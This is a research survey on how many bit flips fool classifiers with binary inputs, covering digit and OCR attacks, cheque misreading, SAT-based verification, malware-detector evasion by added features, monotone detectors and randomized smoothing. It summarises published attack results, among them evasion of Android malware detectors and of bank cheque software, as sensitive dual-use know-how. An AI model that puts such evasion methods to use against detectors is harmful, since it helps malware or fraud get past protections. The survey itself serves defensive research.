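The limits need not apply to real data, because real data fill so little of the space. Suppose every image in one class differs from every image in any other class in at least 2r + 1 pixels. A classifier that returns the class of the nearest of these images will still classify each of them correctly after any r flips, however large n is.

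Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove a general version for continuous inputs in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. They show that a robust classifier exists if the classes mostly occupy separate regions, with few images of one class near the region of another. They also prove a partial converse. If some classifier has an error rate of at most δ against every ℓ2 change of length ε, then at least one class has a fraction 1 − δ of its images in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with nε. The existence proof doesn't give a practical way to find the robust classifier.

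Confusingly, they call data in such small regions "concentrated", although concentration of measure describes data with almost the opposite property.

The limit still applies to noisy copies of a real image. The tester chooses the noise and so knows its distribution exactly, and the bounded-differences argument holds wherever the clean image came from. If a scanner flips pixels independently and the classifier misclassifies 1% of the scans of a page, those scans are on average at most 43 flips from an error.

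These proofs show that the error exists but not how an attacker could find it. For independent bits, *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) gives an attack that raises the error rate from 1% to 99% with a number of flips proportional to √n. The attack runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. That paper's proof covers only error sets that make up more than about 1/√n of the inputs. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extends the method to smaller sets, with the best possible bounds.

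A classifier with no ordinary errors can still be vulnerable if an attacker can turn images of one class into images of another. Dohmatob (2020) derives lower bounds on the error rate under such attacks in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*. Suppose two classes are equally common, and a share q of their images can be paired across the classes so that an attacker can turn the first image of each pair into the second. The classifier must give the same answer for the second image and the altered first one, so it is wrong about one of them, and its error rate under attack is at least q/2. This bound uses the corrupted-instance definition, so some of the unavoidable errors come from changes that actually turn one digit into another.

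### How many flips can a learner guard against?

The √n limits assume that the classifier makes some errors. A classifier that has learned the true rule exactly has an empty error set, so no number of flips can make it wrong. Whether a learner can get close enough to the true rule depends on how many examples it sees.

Gourdeau and colleagues study this question for monotone conjunctions, the required-feature rules described earlier. The learner sees uniformly random inputs with their correct labels. Suppose the attacker may flip ten bits, and the true rule is either A or B, two lists of 20 features with none in common.

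Only about one random input in a million contains all the features on a given list. In a sample of 100,000 examples, most likely every label is 0 under either rule, so the learner can't tell which rule is true. But more than half of random inputs contain at least ten of the features on list B. The attacker can add the missing ones to those inputs, after which rule B gives 1 and rule A almost always still gives 0. Where the rules disagree on an altered input, any classifier is wrong under one of them, so for at least one rule the attack succeeds on more than a quarter of inputs.

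With a budget of ρ flips, the same argument uses lists of 2ρ features, so the learner needs on the order of 4^ρ examples. That is about a thousand for five flips, a million for ten and 7 × 10¹⁹ for 33. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) proves that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the flip budget for monotone conjunctions and for any class of rules that contains them. An earlier lower bound, on the order of 2^(ρ²/n), becomes informative only once ρ reaches about √n.

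If the number of examples may grow only as a fixed power of n, the learner can't guard against a budget that grows faster than log n. Against a budget proportional to log n, an ordinary learning algorithm is enough. Given enough examples, it makes mistakes only on inputs that satisfy some long list of conditions. A random input fails about half of these conditions. If the list is at least four times as long as the flip budget, that is at least twice as many as the attacker can fix, so attacks rarely succeed.

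This positive result also covers decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules that each test at most a fixed number of features. It holds for non-uniform input distributions too, as long as flipping one bit never changes an input's probability by more than a constant factor.

Gourdeau and colleagues point out that the log n threshold comes from the limit on the number of examples. A learner that can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses can identify a monotone conjunction exactly, and is then safe against any number of flips. Parity is easier still, because random examples from the same kind of input distribution are enough to learn it exactly, which gives the same protection.

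Without any restriction on the inputs, a single flip can cause frequent errors even if the classifier makes none on unaltered data. Suppose two features always have the same value in the data, and the true rule copies one of them. No number of examples reveals which one, and flipping either feature makes the two possible rules disagree. For at least one of those rules, a single flip therefore causes an error on at least half of the inputs.

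## How many chosen flips fool trained classifiers of black-and-white images?

Theorems limit how many flips a classifier can withstand on average, but they don't give the smallest number that fools a particular trained network on a particular image. A tester has to search for that number. Finding a set of flips that fools the network gives an upper limit, and proving that no set up to a given size does so gives a lower limit. If no set of six or fewer flips fools the network but some set of seven does, the smallest number is exactly seven.

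### Why random trials miss small harmful sets

A 784-pixel image has about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ subsets of seven pixels, so a computer that tests a million altered images per second would need about 1,100 years to try them all. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) points out that the work of checking every set of k flips grows roughly as the number of pixels to the power k. Even for the 16-by-16-pixel digits in that paper, allowing one more flip can multiply the work by up to 256.

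Random sampling can't replace a search for chosen flips, because harmful sets of flips can be rare even when an image has many weak pixels. Suppose 50 of the 784 pixels are weak, and flipping any seven of them changes the classifier's answer. There are then almost 100 million harmful sets of seven, but a tester who flips seven random pixels would find one only about once in 350 million tries.

Seven rounds of the greedy search described earlier take at most 784 + 783 + … + 778 = 5,467 tests. Those rounds are enough to find a harmful set if flipping a weak pixel lowers the classifier's confidence more than flipping any other pixel.

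Greedy search fails when flips are harmful only in combination. Suppose the classifier's answer changes only if two particular pixels both flip, and flipping either one alone doesn't affect its confidence. The smallest flip count is two, but the first round of the search provides no evidence favoring those pixels, and there are 306,936 possible pairs.

### Attacks on digits, printed words and cheques

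Balkanski and colleagues trained several classifiers on MNIST digits, after turning every grey value below 128 black and the rest white. They attacked 100 images that each classifier got right, using only the confidences it returned. On a convolutional network with 99.0% accuracy, greedy search changed the predicted label of 80% of the images with at most seven flips, or 0.9% of the pixels.

Isolated flipped pixels stand out on a black-and-white image. SCAR, the main attack in the paper, therefore flips only pixels on an edge between black and white, where the change looks like a slightly uneven stroke. To reduce the number of tests, it first tries the neighbours of the last flipped pixel and any pixels that were especially damaging in the previous round. SCAR needs slightly more flips than plain greedy search but far fewer tests.

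Balkanski and colleagues compared these attacks with two that pick pixels at random. SimBA flips a random pixel and keeps the flip if it lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Pointwise adds random black and white specks until the label changes, then restores pixels one at a time as long as the label stays wrong. The limit on flips was a fifth of the number of foreground pixels in each character, or roughly 20 for a typical MNIST digit.

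SimBA succeeded on about 40% of the digits and Pointwise on about 85%, while both greedy attacks came close to 100%. On images of whole handwritten numbers, which have about 50,000 pixels, SimBA's success rate was below 20% because its flips were scattered over several digits. Both random methods use the classifier's responses to decide which flips to keep, so they are much stronger than only flipping bits at random.

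The attacks also worked on Tesseract, a widely used open-source program for reading printed text. Balkanski and colleagues gave it 100 four-letter words that it read correctly, and counted an attack as successful only if Tesseract then read a different word that was in the English dictionary. For about half of the words, flipping one pixel was enough, so the minimum for those words is exactly one flip. SCAR made Tesseract read "lone" as "tone" and "warp" as "war".

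For the word "idle", most pixel flips raised Tesseract's confidence in the correct reading, but a few, which tended to be next to each other, lowered it sharply. Random flips would therefore mostly have worked against the attacker. On the full set of words, however, Pointwise had the highest success rate. The greedy attacks got stuck more often than they had on digits, possibly because many words are several letters away from the nearest other valid word.

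Cheques are harder to attack because the software reads the amount twice, once in digits and once in words, and flags the cheque if the two readings differ, so an attacker has to make both readings give the same wrong amount. Balkanski and colleagues licensed software from suppliers to major US banks and succeeded on 19 of 111 cheques. In one case, the software read a cheque for $401 as $701, with at least 80% confidence in both readings.

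In about three quarters of the successful attacks, both readers had at least 50% confidence in the wrong amount. These attacks flipped an average of 11.8 pixels in the digits and 14.9 in the words, on scans about 1,000 pixels wide. They needed an average of more than 10,000 queries per cheque. The flips were made to the image file, so the result doesn't show that marks on paper would still work after being photographed.

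Balkanski and colleagues conclude from the template classifier and the near-majority vote described earlier that no attack can guarantee success on every classifier with a small number of flips. They also construct simple classifiers on which SCAR needs a number of flips proportional to the image size for most images. The low counts on digits and words are therefore due to the trained systems they attacked, rather than to binary images in general.

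### Distances for correct and incorrect answers

De Palma and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on a different task, telling odd digits from even ones. They turned MNIST images into strings of 784 bits, using a brightness threshold of 25 out of 255. The 400 networks in their main test had an average accuracy of 98.8%.

In a separate test with 20 networks and half as much training, greedy search took an average of 10.47 flips to change a network's answer on correctly classified test images, but only 2.30 on misclassified ones. For training images, the averages were 10.61 and 1.42.

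With only two possible answers, changing a wrong answer makes it right, provided the flips don't alter the digit itself. Correcting a network's mistake therefore typically took two or three flips. On random strings, changing a trained network's answer took close to 4.3 flips on average, the value the theory predicts for untrained networks.

The 10.47 flips aren't directly comparable with the seven flips in the Balkanski experiment. An attacker on a ten-class network can aim for any of nine wrong labels, while on the odd-or-even task turning a 3 into a 5 doesn't help because both are odd. Also, the 10.47 is an average, while the seven flips cover 80% of images.

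De Palma and colleagues measured random-flip counts only for untrained networks, so their experiments don't show how many random flips a trained digit classifier withstands, or how large the gap between random and chosen flip counts is after training.

### Using gradients on binary inputs

An attacker with full access to a network can also use its gradient, but rounding to 0 or 1 normally erases the small steps that gradient attacks take. *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision* (Büchel, Lenz and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways around this.

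One attack adds its small steps to a grey copy of the image but computes each gradient on the rounded version. After the last step, it ranks the pixels by how far their grey values have moved and flips them in that order until the label changes. The other attack, SpikeFool, estimates where the nearest boundary lies, looks for a way to reach it by changing few pixels, rounds the result and repeats. A minimum step size keeps the search from stalling just short of the boundary.

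The SpikeFool paper tested attacks on a binarized MNIST network that had 99.1% accuracy and was similar to the convolutional one in the Balkanski experiment. The paper's own implementation of SCAR succeeded on every image but needed a median of 1,175 queries. SpikeFool found small sets of flips that fooled the network in much less time. Some of its changes also made sense to people. In one example, a few added pixels closed the upper left of a 7, making it look like a 9 to a human reader too, so the network's new answer was arguably correct.

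SpikeFool is designed mainly to attack binary video. An event camera records a 1 only when a pixel gets brighter or darker, so a recording divided into short time steps is a long binary input. On recordings of MNIST digits with 60 time steps, SpikeFool changed a median of 256 bits and succeeded more than 99% of the time. An earlier attack needed a median of 865 on the same data, and another needed more than 32,000, so an upper limit can depend heavily on the attack used. Nearly all of SpikeFool's flips turned a 0 into a 1. In one run, it added an average of 214 events per recording and removed fewer than eight.

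Büchel and colleagues also compared chosen and random changes. They designed small patches of events to make a network report a particular hand gesture wherever the patch appeared within the area of the original gesture. Averaged over 11 target gestures, these patches worked 77% of the time in simulation. Random patches of the same size, whose pixels each had a 50% chance of firing at every time step, worked 19% of the time. Two waving gestures accounted for most of the random patches' successes, and random patches never worked for four of the other targets.

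Adversarial training increased the number of flips that SpikeFool needed on gesture recordings. A light version raised the median from 438 to 511 and improved accuracy from 79.2% to 81.4%. A stronger version raised the median to 1,434 but reduced accuracy to 75.3%. The attack still succeeded on more than 97% of recordings with either version.

### Proving that no harmful set exists

A failed attack doesn't rule out a harmful set, but an exact solver can. The method works best on binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal values can each take only two values. A neuron in such a network outputs 1 exactly when enough of its inputs match its weights, which is a statement that a logical formula can express. To check an image, a tester combines three conditions in one formula:

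- Every neuron follows its rule.
- The input differs from the image in at most k bits.
- The network's answer is different from the original one.

A satisfiability (SAT) solver then looks for values that make the whole formula true. If it finds some, they describe a harmful set of flips. If it proves none exist, the smallest flip count is greater than k. Repeating this for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the exact minimum. Integer programming does the same with equations and inequalities, and can minimize the number of flips directly.

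*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) presented the first exact translation of a deep network into a logical formula. Their MNIST network had five blocks of layers and 95.7% accuracy, and a typical formula had about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. Their SAT method reached an answer within five minutes per image for between 180 and 191 of 200 digits, depending on the perturbation budget.

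Those budgets let an attacker change each pixel by up to 1, 3 or 5 grey levels (an ℓ∞ limit), so the results aren't flip counts. The network first thresholded each grey image, so the attacker could flip only pixels already close to the threshold.

Solvers have since become much faster. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that handles each neuron's rule directly instead of translating it into many small clauses. It sets a neuron's output to 1 as soon as enough inputs match. In tests, it answered all 960 questions about whether a binarized network changes its answer within a given Hamming distance, each within 75 seconds. An earlier specialized solver took up to 309 seconds.

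In 835 of the 960 cases, a harmful input existed, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it. In the other 125, the solver concluded that none exists, and that conclusion is only as reliable as the solver. Yang and colleagues therefore had the solver write a proof for a separate program to check, and 124 of the 125 proofs passed within the time limit. This extra step exposed a bug in their solver that had led it to draw wrong conclusions about some neurons.

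*Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deciding whether any input makes a binarized network give a particular answer is NP-complete. All known methods for solving this problem can take exponential time in the worst case. Checking for harmful flips is at least as hard in general, because an attacker allowed to flip all n input bits can reach every possible input.

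A search can run faster if it doesn't have to prove that no harmful set of flips exists. *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (Singh, Saeedi and Zhang, 2026) combines the number of flips and a penalty for each violated network constraint into a single quantity to minimize, a form that some specialized optimization hardware accepts. On a binarized network for 784-pixel digits, the best solver found a set of flips that fooled the network when allowed to flip up to 128 of 256 selected pixels. On a smaller two-class network with a limit of 15 flips, a Fujitsu digital annealer found such a set in 0.37 seconds, compared with 61 seconds for a standard commercial solver. A quantum annealer failed, satisfying only 356 of the 1,273 constraints.

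Despite the title, this method can't verify that a network is robust, because a harmful set may exist even when the search finds none. If the search does find one, running the network confirms it. The ten-class network had only seven hidden neurons and 66% accuracy.

### Counting every harmful input

An exact or approximate count of the misclassified inputs within k flips of an image can be used to study both chosen and random flips. If the count is zero, fooling the classifier takes more than k flips. Otherwise, dividing the count by the total number of inputs within k flips gives the chance that one picked at random is misclassified.

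Yang and colleagues also estimate such counts. Their method adds random parity conditions to the formula, each ruling out about half of the remaining harmful inputs. When only a few are left, it counts them and doubles the result once for each added condition. With their settings, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count at least 80% of the time. They obtained machine-checked estimates for 827 of the 960 questions.

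*BDD4BNN* (2021) instead obtains exact counts from binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that lead from the input bits to the classifier's answer. Building a diagram takes a lot of computation, but counting with it is quick. The method worked for all possible inputs to a network with 36 input bits, but not for one with 64. It can handle much larger inputs if it considers only those within a few flips of a given image.

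The experiments used ten MNIST digits, one per class. Three networks classified the digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, and 17 of the 30 classifications were correct before any flips. For those 17, the smallest number of flips that fooled the network ranged from 1 to 5 and averaged 2.4. The next table shows the results for the most accurate network, which classified 77% of test images correctly. The table omits the three digits that this network misclassified before any flips.

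| Digit (100 pixels) | Smallest flip count | Largest distance within which at most 3% of inputs are misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | at least 5 |
| 6 | 2 | at least 4 |
| 7 | 2 | at least 4 |

For the 2, the 6 and the 7, two chosen flips change the classifier's answer, but at most 3% of all inputs within four flips are misclassified. About 96% of the inputs within four flips are exactly four flips away, so this rate is almost the same as the error rate for four random flips. The 1 and the 3 are vulnerable to both chosen and random flips. For each, at least four of the 100 pixels change the answer when flipped alone, so even a short random test would probably reveal the weakness.

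A network that classifies full-size, 28-by-28 digits with 88% accuracy withstood more flips. For eight of the ten images, no set of up to six flips caused an error. One flip was enough for the image of a 1, and the network misclassified the image of a 5 before any flips. Part of the difference comes from image size, since one pixel in a 10-by-10 image covers as much of the digit as about eight pixels in a 28-by-28 image.

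Highly accurate classifiers can differ greatly in how many flips they withstand. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) also used decision diagrams to measure robustness exactly, and found such a difference between two highly accurate networks trained on the same handwritten digits.

### The measured counts compared

| Task | Input size n | Search method | Flips needed | Kind of result | Source |
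|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ten classes, 99.0% accuracy | 784 | Greedy | at most 7 for 80% of images | Upper limit | Balkanski and colleagues |
| Printed words, Tesseract | not reported | Greedy | 1 for about half of 100 words | Exact | Balkanski and colleagues |
| Cheques misread with high confidence | scans about 1,000 pixels wide | SCAR | 11.8 in digits and 14.9 in words, on average | Upper limit | Balkanski and colleagues |
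| Odd or even digits, classified correctly | 784 | Greedy | 10.47 on average | Upper limit | De Palma and colleagues |
| Odd or even digits, misclassified | 784 | Greedy | 2.30 on average | Upper limit | De Palma and colleagues |
| Event-camera digits | 60 time steps | SpikeFool | median 256 | Upper limit | Büchel and colleagues |
| Event-camera gestures | 20 time steps | SpikeFool | median 116 to 311, depending on settings | Upper limit | Büchel and colleagues |
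| Two-class digits, binarized network | 784 | Digital annealer | at most 15 for one image | Upper limit | Singh and colleagues |
| Small digits, three binarized networks | 100 | Decision diagrams | 1 to 5, average 2.4 | Exact | *BDD4BNN* |
| Digits, one binarized network | 784 | Decision diagrams | 1 for one image | Exact | *BDD4BNN* |
| Digits, same network | 784 | Decision diagrams | at least 7 for eight images | Lower limit | *BDD4BNN* |

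The exact counts and the lower limit for digits come from binarized networks with accuracies between 71% and 88%. The attacks on digit classifiers with about 99% accuracy give only upper limits, so the smallest number of flips that fools those classifiers could be lower than the table shows. None of these experiments measured random-flip counts for the more accurate classifiers.

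## What changes when only some bits can be flipped, as in malware detection?

An attacker can flip any pixel of a digit image in either direction, but a malware writer has less freedom because the program must still work after the change. Many malware detectors classify a program without running it. They use a binary vector that records which features the program has, such as the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses it contains.

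Adding a feature to a program is usually easy, since a program can contain code that it never runs, but removing one may break the program. Most research in this area therefore assumes that the attacker can flip bits from 0 to 1 but not from 1 to 0. The attacker benefits only from errors in which the detector labels malware as harmless.

### Long vectors with few 1s

DREBIN, a widely used collection of 129,013 Android apps, includes 5,560 malicious ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) represents each app by 545,333 features. The average app has only 48 of them. The average malicious app has 62, and no malicious app has more than 666. Over half of the features are network addresses, most of which appear in only one app.

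If a tester flips each bit with probability p = 0.01, an average app loses about half a feature and gains about 5,450, more than a hundred times its original number. About 97% of the added features are network addresses or names of app components, because those two kinds make up 97% of the feature list. A detector's output on such an input is little evidence of how it classifies real apps.

A realistic random test needs separate probabilities for adding and removing features. If a single flip probability p is low enough to add only 20 features on average, the noise removes at least one of a malicious app's 62 features in only about 1 in 440 trials. If p is high enough to remove one of them on average, the noise also adds about 8,800.

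Hamming distance also describes the attacker's options poorly. Turning an average malicious app into an average harmless one takes at most 62 + 48 = 110 flips, enough to delete all its features and add the other app's. A budget of 110 flips therefore allows a change that leaves the app no longer malware, but rules out adding 200 features, which may take a real attacker almost no effort. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out that victims don't look at a program's code the way they look at a picture, so the size of a change hardly matters if the program still works.

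### Early attacks with 20 additions

The idea of evading a detector by adding benign content is older than neural malware detectors. According to *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026), Lowd and Meek showed more than twenty years ago that spammers could get past filters by adding words typical of legitimate email.

Grosse and colleagues let an attacker add at most 20 features, all of them entries in the file where an app declares its components and permissions. Across networks of various sizes, between 35% and 84% of the malware each network had detected then passed as harmless, with an average of 10.5 to 17.8 additions. For comparison, twenty random flips would typically add about eleven network addresses, eight component names and at most one or two other features.

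Grosse and colleagues tried to defend networks by training them only on the declared features, but this raised the attack's success rate from about 62% to as much as 99%. The attacker could add those features, so the defence had removed the evidence that the attacker could not change.

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) plot error rates against increasing budgets for digit images, faces and DREBIN apps, because a success rate at one budget doesn't show how quickly a detector fails as the budget grows. They also study attackers who can't inspect the detector and have to develop their attacks on a substitute model. These attackers do better when they use the whole budget to make the substitute as confident as possible in the wrong answer. A change that only just fools the substitute may not fool the real detector, so an attacker may need many more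 flips than the minimum that fools the substitute.

### Eight detectors under a stronger attack

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, searched directly for adversarial inputs at small Hamming distances from the original apps. Their detectors used the 10,000 most frequent features in MalScan, a collection of 23,196 Android apps. The attacker had full knowledge of each detector, and the test covered 3,104 malicious apps.

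| Detector | Evasion within 10 flips | Within 50 flips | No limit | Median flips when successful | False alarms on harmless apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 4 | 3.1% |
| Four networks with an added alarm for altered apps | 91.2% to 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 4 | 4.3% to 10.6% |
| Adversarial training with one attack (AT-rFGSM) | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% | 10 | 6.5% |
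| Adversarial training with several attacks (AT-MaxMA) | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% | 30 | 9.6% |
| Adversarial training plus an alarm (PAD-SMA) | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% | 13 | 10.4% |

Flipping four of the 10,000 features was typically enough to evade the ordinary network, and the four added alarms didn't raise the number of flips needed. Adversarial training raised it, but at least doubled the false alarm rate. Even the best defences mostly failed when the attacker could make unlimited flips.

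These results depend heavily on the attack. In earlier tests, 15 gradient-based attacks with no limit on flips evaded PAD-SMA at most 16.6% of the time, compared with 94.6% here. The results also depend on how an attack's changes are rounded to whole flips. One attack designed for continuous inputs evaded the ordinary network 49% of the time with the better of two standard rounding methods, and 100% of the time with a method that Jafari and Shameli-Sendi developed.

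The attacker's knowledge also made a large difference. An attacker who didn't know about PAD-SMA's alarm evaded the full system only 3.3% of the time.

The search could remove features as well as add them, and it altered feature vectors rather than the apps themselves. An attacker who can only add features needs at least as many flips as one who can do both, so the median number of additions needed may be higher than the medians in the table.

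### Random additions taken from harmless apps

Herzog and colleagues include two random attackers in a test on Android apps uploaded to Google Play. The detectors were trained on apps from 2021, given 400 new labels a month, and attacked from July 2022 to December 2024. Each attacker could add up to 100 fragments of code from harmless apps. The success rate is the share of malware caught before the attack that evades the detector afterward, averaged over 13 detectors without a monotone design (explained below).

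| How the attacker chose the fragments | Average evasion | Range across detectors |
|---|---|---|
| At random, without knowing the detector's features | 62.3% | 12.2% to 97.6% |
| At random, among fragments that add a feature the detector uses | 82.8% | 15.3% to 99.9% |
| At random, keeping only those that lower the malware score | 89.5% | 36.5% to 100% |
| By a search guided by the detector's responses | 61.3% | 15.3% to 99.8% |
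| With full knowledge of the detector | 96.4% | 64.4% to 100% |

The random attackers stop as soon as the detector's classification changes, as in a random-flip count, but they don't flip features uniformly. Their fragments come from harmless apps, so they tend to add features that make a detector more likely to classify an app as harmless. This probably explains why they succeed so often.

The gap between 62.3% and 96.4% is a difference in success rates at one generous budget, not in numbers of flips, so it isn't directly comparable with the seemingly larger gaps found for images. A fragment can add several features at once, so adding 100 fragments can flip far more than 100 bits. With a smaller budget, the attacker with full knowledge might have a larger advantage.

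For some detectors, the gap was large even at this budget. RAMDA, a detector designed to resist added features, missed 12.2% of the malware under blind random additions and 64.4% when the attacker had full knowledge. A standard two-layer network missed about half under blind random additions and all of it under the full-knowledge attack.

### Why additions can't fool a monotone detector

A detector is monotone if adding a feature never lowers its malware score. Let f be the score and τ the threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. If x′ contains every feature of x and possibly others, then

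f(x′) ≥ f(x).

If f(x) is at least τ, so is f(x′), and the detector still flags the program. This holds however many features the attacker adds.

In the equal vote over 784 pixels described earlier, twelve chosen flips changed the answer from 1 to −1 on the image with a score of 22. All twelve turned a 1 into a −1. Because the vote is monotone, an attacker who can only turn −1s into 1s can't change that answer.

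Monotone detectors can still be fragile in Hamming distance. Suppose a rule flags any app that has at least one of 100 listed features, and a malicious app has exactly one of them. Removing that feature evades the rule, so the smallest flip count is 1, but an attacker who can only add features can never evade it.

Under random noise at p = 0.01, the malicious app escapes only about 0.4% of the time, because the noise must remove its one listed feature and add none of the other 99. A harmless app with no listed features sets off a false alarm 63% of the time. Neither result reveals that the rule is completely safe against additions.

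Ordinary detectors aren't monotone because they count evidence that an app is harmless as well as evidence that it is malicious. In a linear detector's weighted sum, features typical of harmless apps have negative weights, and enough of these features cancel any amount of malicious evidence. The same can happen in the sums that a neural network's first layer computes.

A simple remedy is to forbid negative weights, but the restriction has to apply to every layer. When Herzog and colleagues restricted only the last layer of a network, the attacker with full knowledge still evaded it every time.

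Their own detector, MalSets, avoids the sum. It works in three steps:

1. A small network turns each feature of the app into a list of 200 numbers.
2. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps only the largest number that any feature produced.
3. The malware score is a weighted sum of those maxima, with no negative weights.

Adding a feature can't lower a maximum, so the score can't fall. The network in the first step needs no restriction, because it processes each feature separately. MalSets also takes features as text, which lets it use features that first appear after training. Such features made up 85% of the distinct features in later apps in this test.

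### The cost in accuracy

A monotone detector can't count any feature as evidence that a program is harmless. If a harmless app contains every feature of a malicious one, the detector must give the harmless app at least as high a score, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app. Herzog and colleagues find this problem for 32% of the malware with a fixed list of 10,000 features, 14% with 100,000 features, and 3% with all features.

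Accuracy here means the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 100.

| Type of detector | F1, ordinary version | Evasion with full knowledge | F1, monotone version | Evasion with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 100% | 23.6 | 0% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 100% | 23.9 | 0% |
| Two-layer network | 37.5 | 100% | 13.1 | 0% |
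| Maxima over features (MalSets) | 48.1 | 96.5% | 38.4 | 0% |

All the scores are low partly because only about a tenth of the apps were malware and the test apps were newer than most of the training data. Monotonicity lowers the F1 score by amounts ranging from about a fifth for MalSets to almost two thirds for the two-layer network. MalSets scores slightly higher than the ordinary two-layer network when nobody attacks.

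Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how much of their malware attackers alter to avoid detection. Without attacks, the unrestricted version of MalSets led by almost ten points. When an attacker with full knowledge altered every malicious app, the unrestricted version's F1 score fell to 2.3. Adding altered apps to the monthly training data raised it to 36.7 or 30.3, depending on how far the attacker pushed the score down. MalSets stayed at 38.4.

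Gimenez and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy on Windows programs. They hand-picked 40 features that an attacker without the source code can hardly reduce. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a random malicious program gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Making boosted trees monotone lowered the AUC from 92.3% to 76.2%.

Eight attacks on 200 malicious programs all failed against the monotone trees, but the ordinary trees also withstood them on 99% of the programs. Most of the measured resistance therefore came from the choice of features. Making the trees monotone added a guarantee against any attack, even an untested one, that can't reduce any of the 40 features.

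They also prove the converse, that any detector an attacker can't evade with the allowed changes is equivalent to a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features. If the detector gives a yes-or-no answer, the answer itself can serve as the transformed feature, because the allowed changes can turn it from "harmless" to "malicious" but never back. So requiring monotonicity doesn't exclude any robust detector in principle, though the proof doesn't provide a way to find good features.

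### When adding code lowers a feature

The guarantee requires that additions to the program never lower a feature's value. This holds for features that record whether something is present, but not for proportions. EMBER, a standard set of features for Windows programs, includes the share of each byte value in a program's readable text. Adding text that lacks a given byte value lowers that value's share.

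On EMBER features, the monotone boosted trees of Gimenez and colleagues withstood all eight attacks on only 73.5% of the programs, compared with 75.0% for ordinary trees. Gimenez and colleagues also tested models using only the features that a sample of known attacks never lowered. With those features, the monotone trees withstood every attack in the test and had an AUC of 86.7%. An ordinary random forest, which averages many decision trees, also withstood every attack and had a higher AUC of 95.2%. Neither result rules out a new attack that lowers one of the remaining features.

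Budgets for Windows malware often count changed bytes instead of changed features. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) ranks 30 detectors partly by how much malware they still catch as an attacker inserts or replaces more bytes. On a robustness scale from 0 to 1, boosted trees with EMBER features score 0.80, while MalConv, a network that reads raw bytes, scores 0.18. Byte counts don't convert to flips at a fixed rate, since a short insertion may change many features and a long one only a few.

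Monotone detectors also give no protection against an attacker who can remove malicious features while keeping the program working. Herzog and colleagues exclude removing or disguising existing code from their tests, although both are feasible. The relevant measure for such an attacker is the smallest number of removals that brings the score below the threshold, which may be as low as one for a monotone detector.

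## Can random flips be used to prove resistance to chosen ones?

A monotone detector is safe only against additions, and it has to be designed to be monotone. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier of binary inputs and gives a guarantee against flips in both directions. The user makes many copies of an input, flips each bit of each copy with probability p, classifies the copies and returns the most common answer. The larger that answer's share of the copies, the more chosen flips it provably withstands.

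*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) notes that the guarantee covers the vote, not the original classifier. Suppose a classifier is wrong about only one image, which is one flip away from a 784-pixel digit. A single chosen flip is enough to fool it on that digit. But at p = 0.2, the noise produces the bad image less than once in 10⁷⁶ copies, so the vote is effectively unanimous and withstands many flips. Getting this protection requires using the vote for every prediction, which takes more computation.

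### The worst classifier with a given vote share

The vote share is the fraction of noisy copies that get the winning answer. To certify r flips, a tester has to show that no classifier with the observed vote share could lose its majority after r chosen flips. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, solved this problem for discrete data. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, found a shorter solution, which runs as follows for bits:

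1. The attacker flips r bits. The noise acts on all the other bits in the same way before and after the attack, so only the r attacked bits matter.
2. Sort the noisy copies into r + 1 groups by m, the number of attacked bits on which a copy agrees with the altered input. A copy of the original input falls into group m with probability C(r, m) pᵐ(1 − p)ʳ⁻ᵐ, where C(r, m) is the number of ways to choose m bits out of r. For a copy of the altered input, the probability is C(r, m) (1 − p)ᵐpʳ⁻ᵐ.
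3. Group m is therefore ((1 − p)/p)^(2m − r) times as common among copies of the altered input as among copies of the original. If p is below one half, this ratio is largest for m = r.
4. The worst classifier makes its errors where they cost few votes before the attack and many after it. It errs on group r first, then on group r − 1, and so on, until it has made all the errors that the observed vote share allows.
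5. If the original answer still has a majority among copies of the altered input, no classifier with this vote share can lose the vote after r flips.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) describes the fourth step as a fractional knapsack problem, which is like filling a bag with the most valuable goods first and taking only part of the last item.

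For a small number of flips and two classes, the result is a short formula. Group r makes up (1 − p)ʳ of the altered input's copies. If that is at least half, the worst classifier can force a tie by erring on part of group r alone, and these errors make up ½(p/(1 − p))ʳ of the original input's copies. The vote therefore withstands any r flips if

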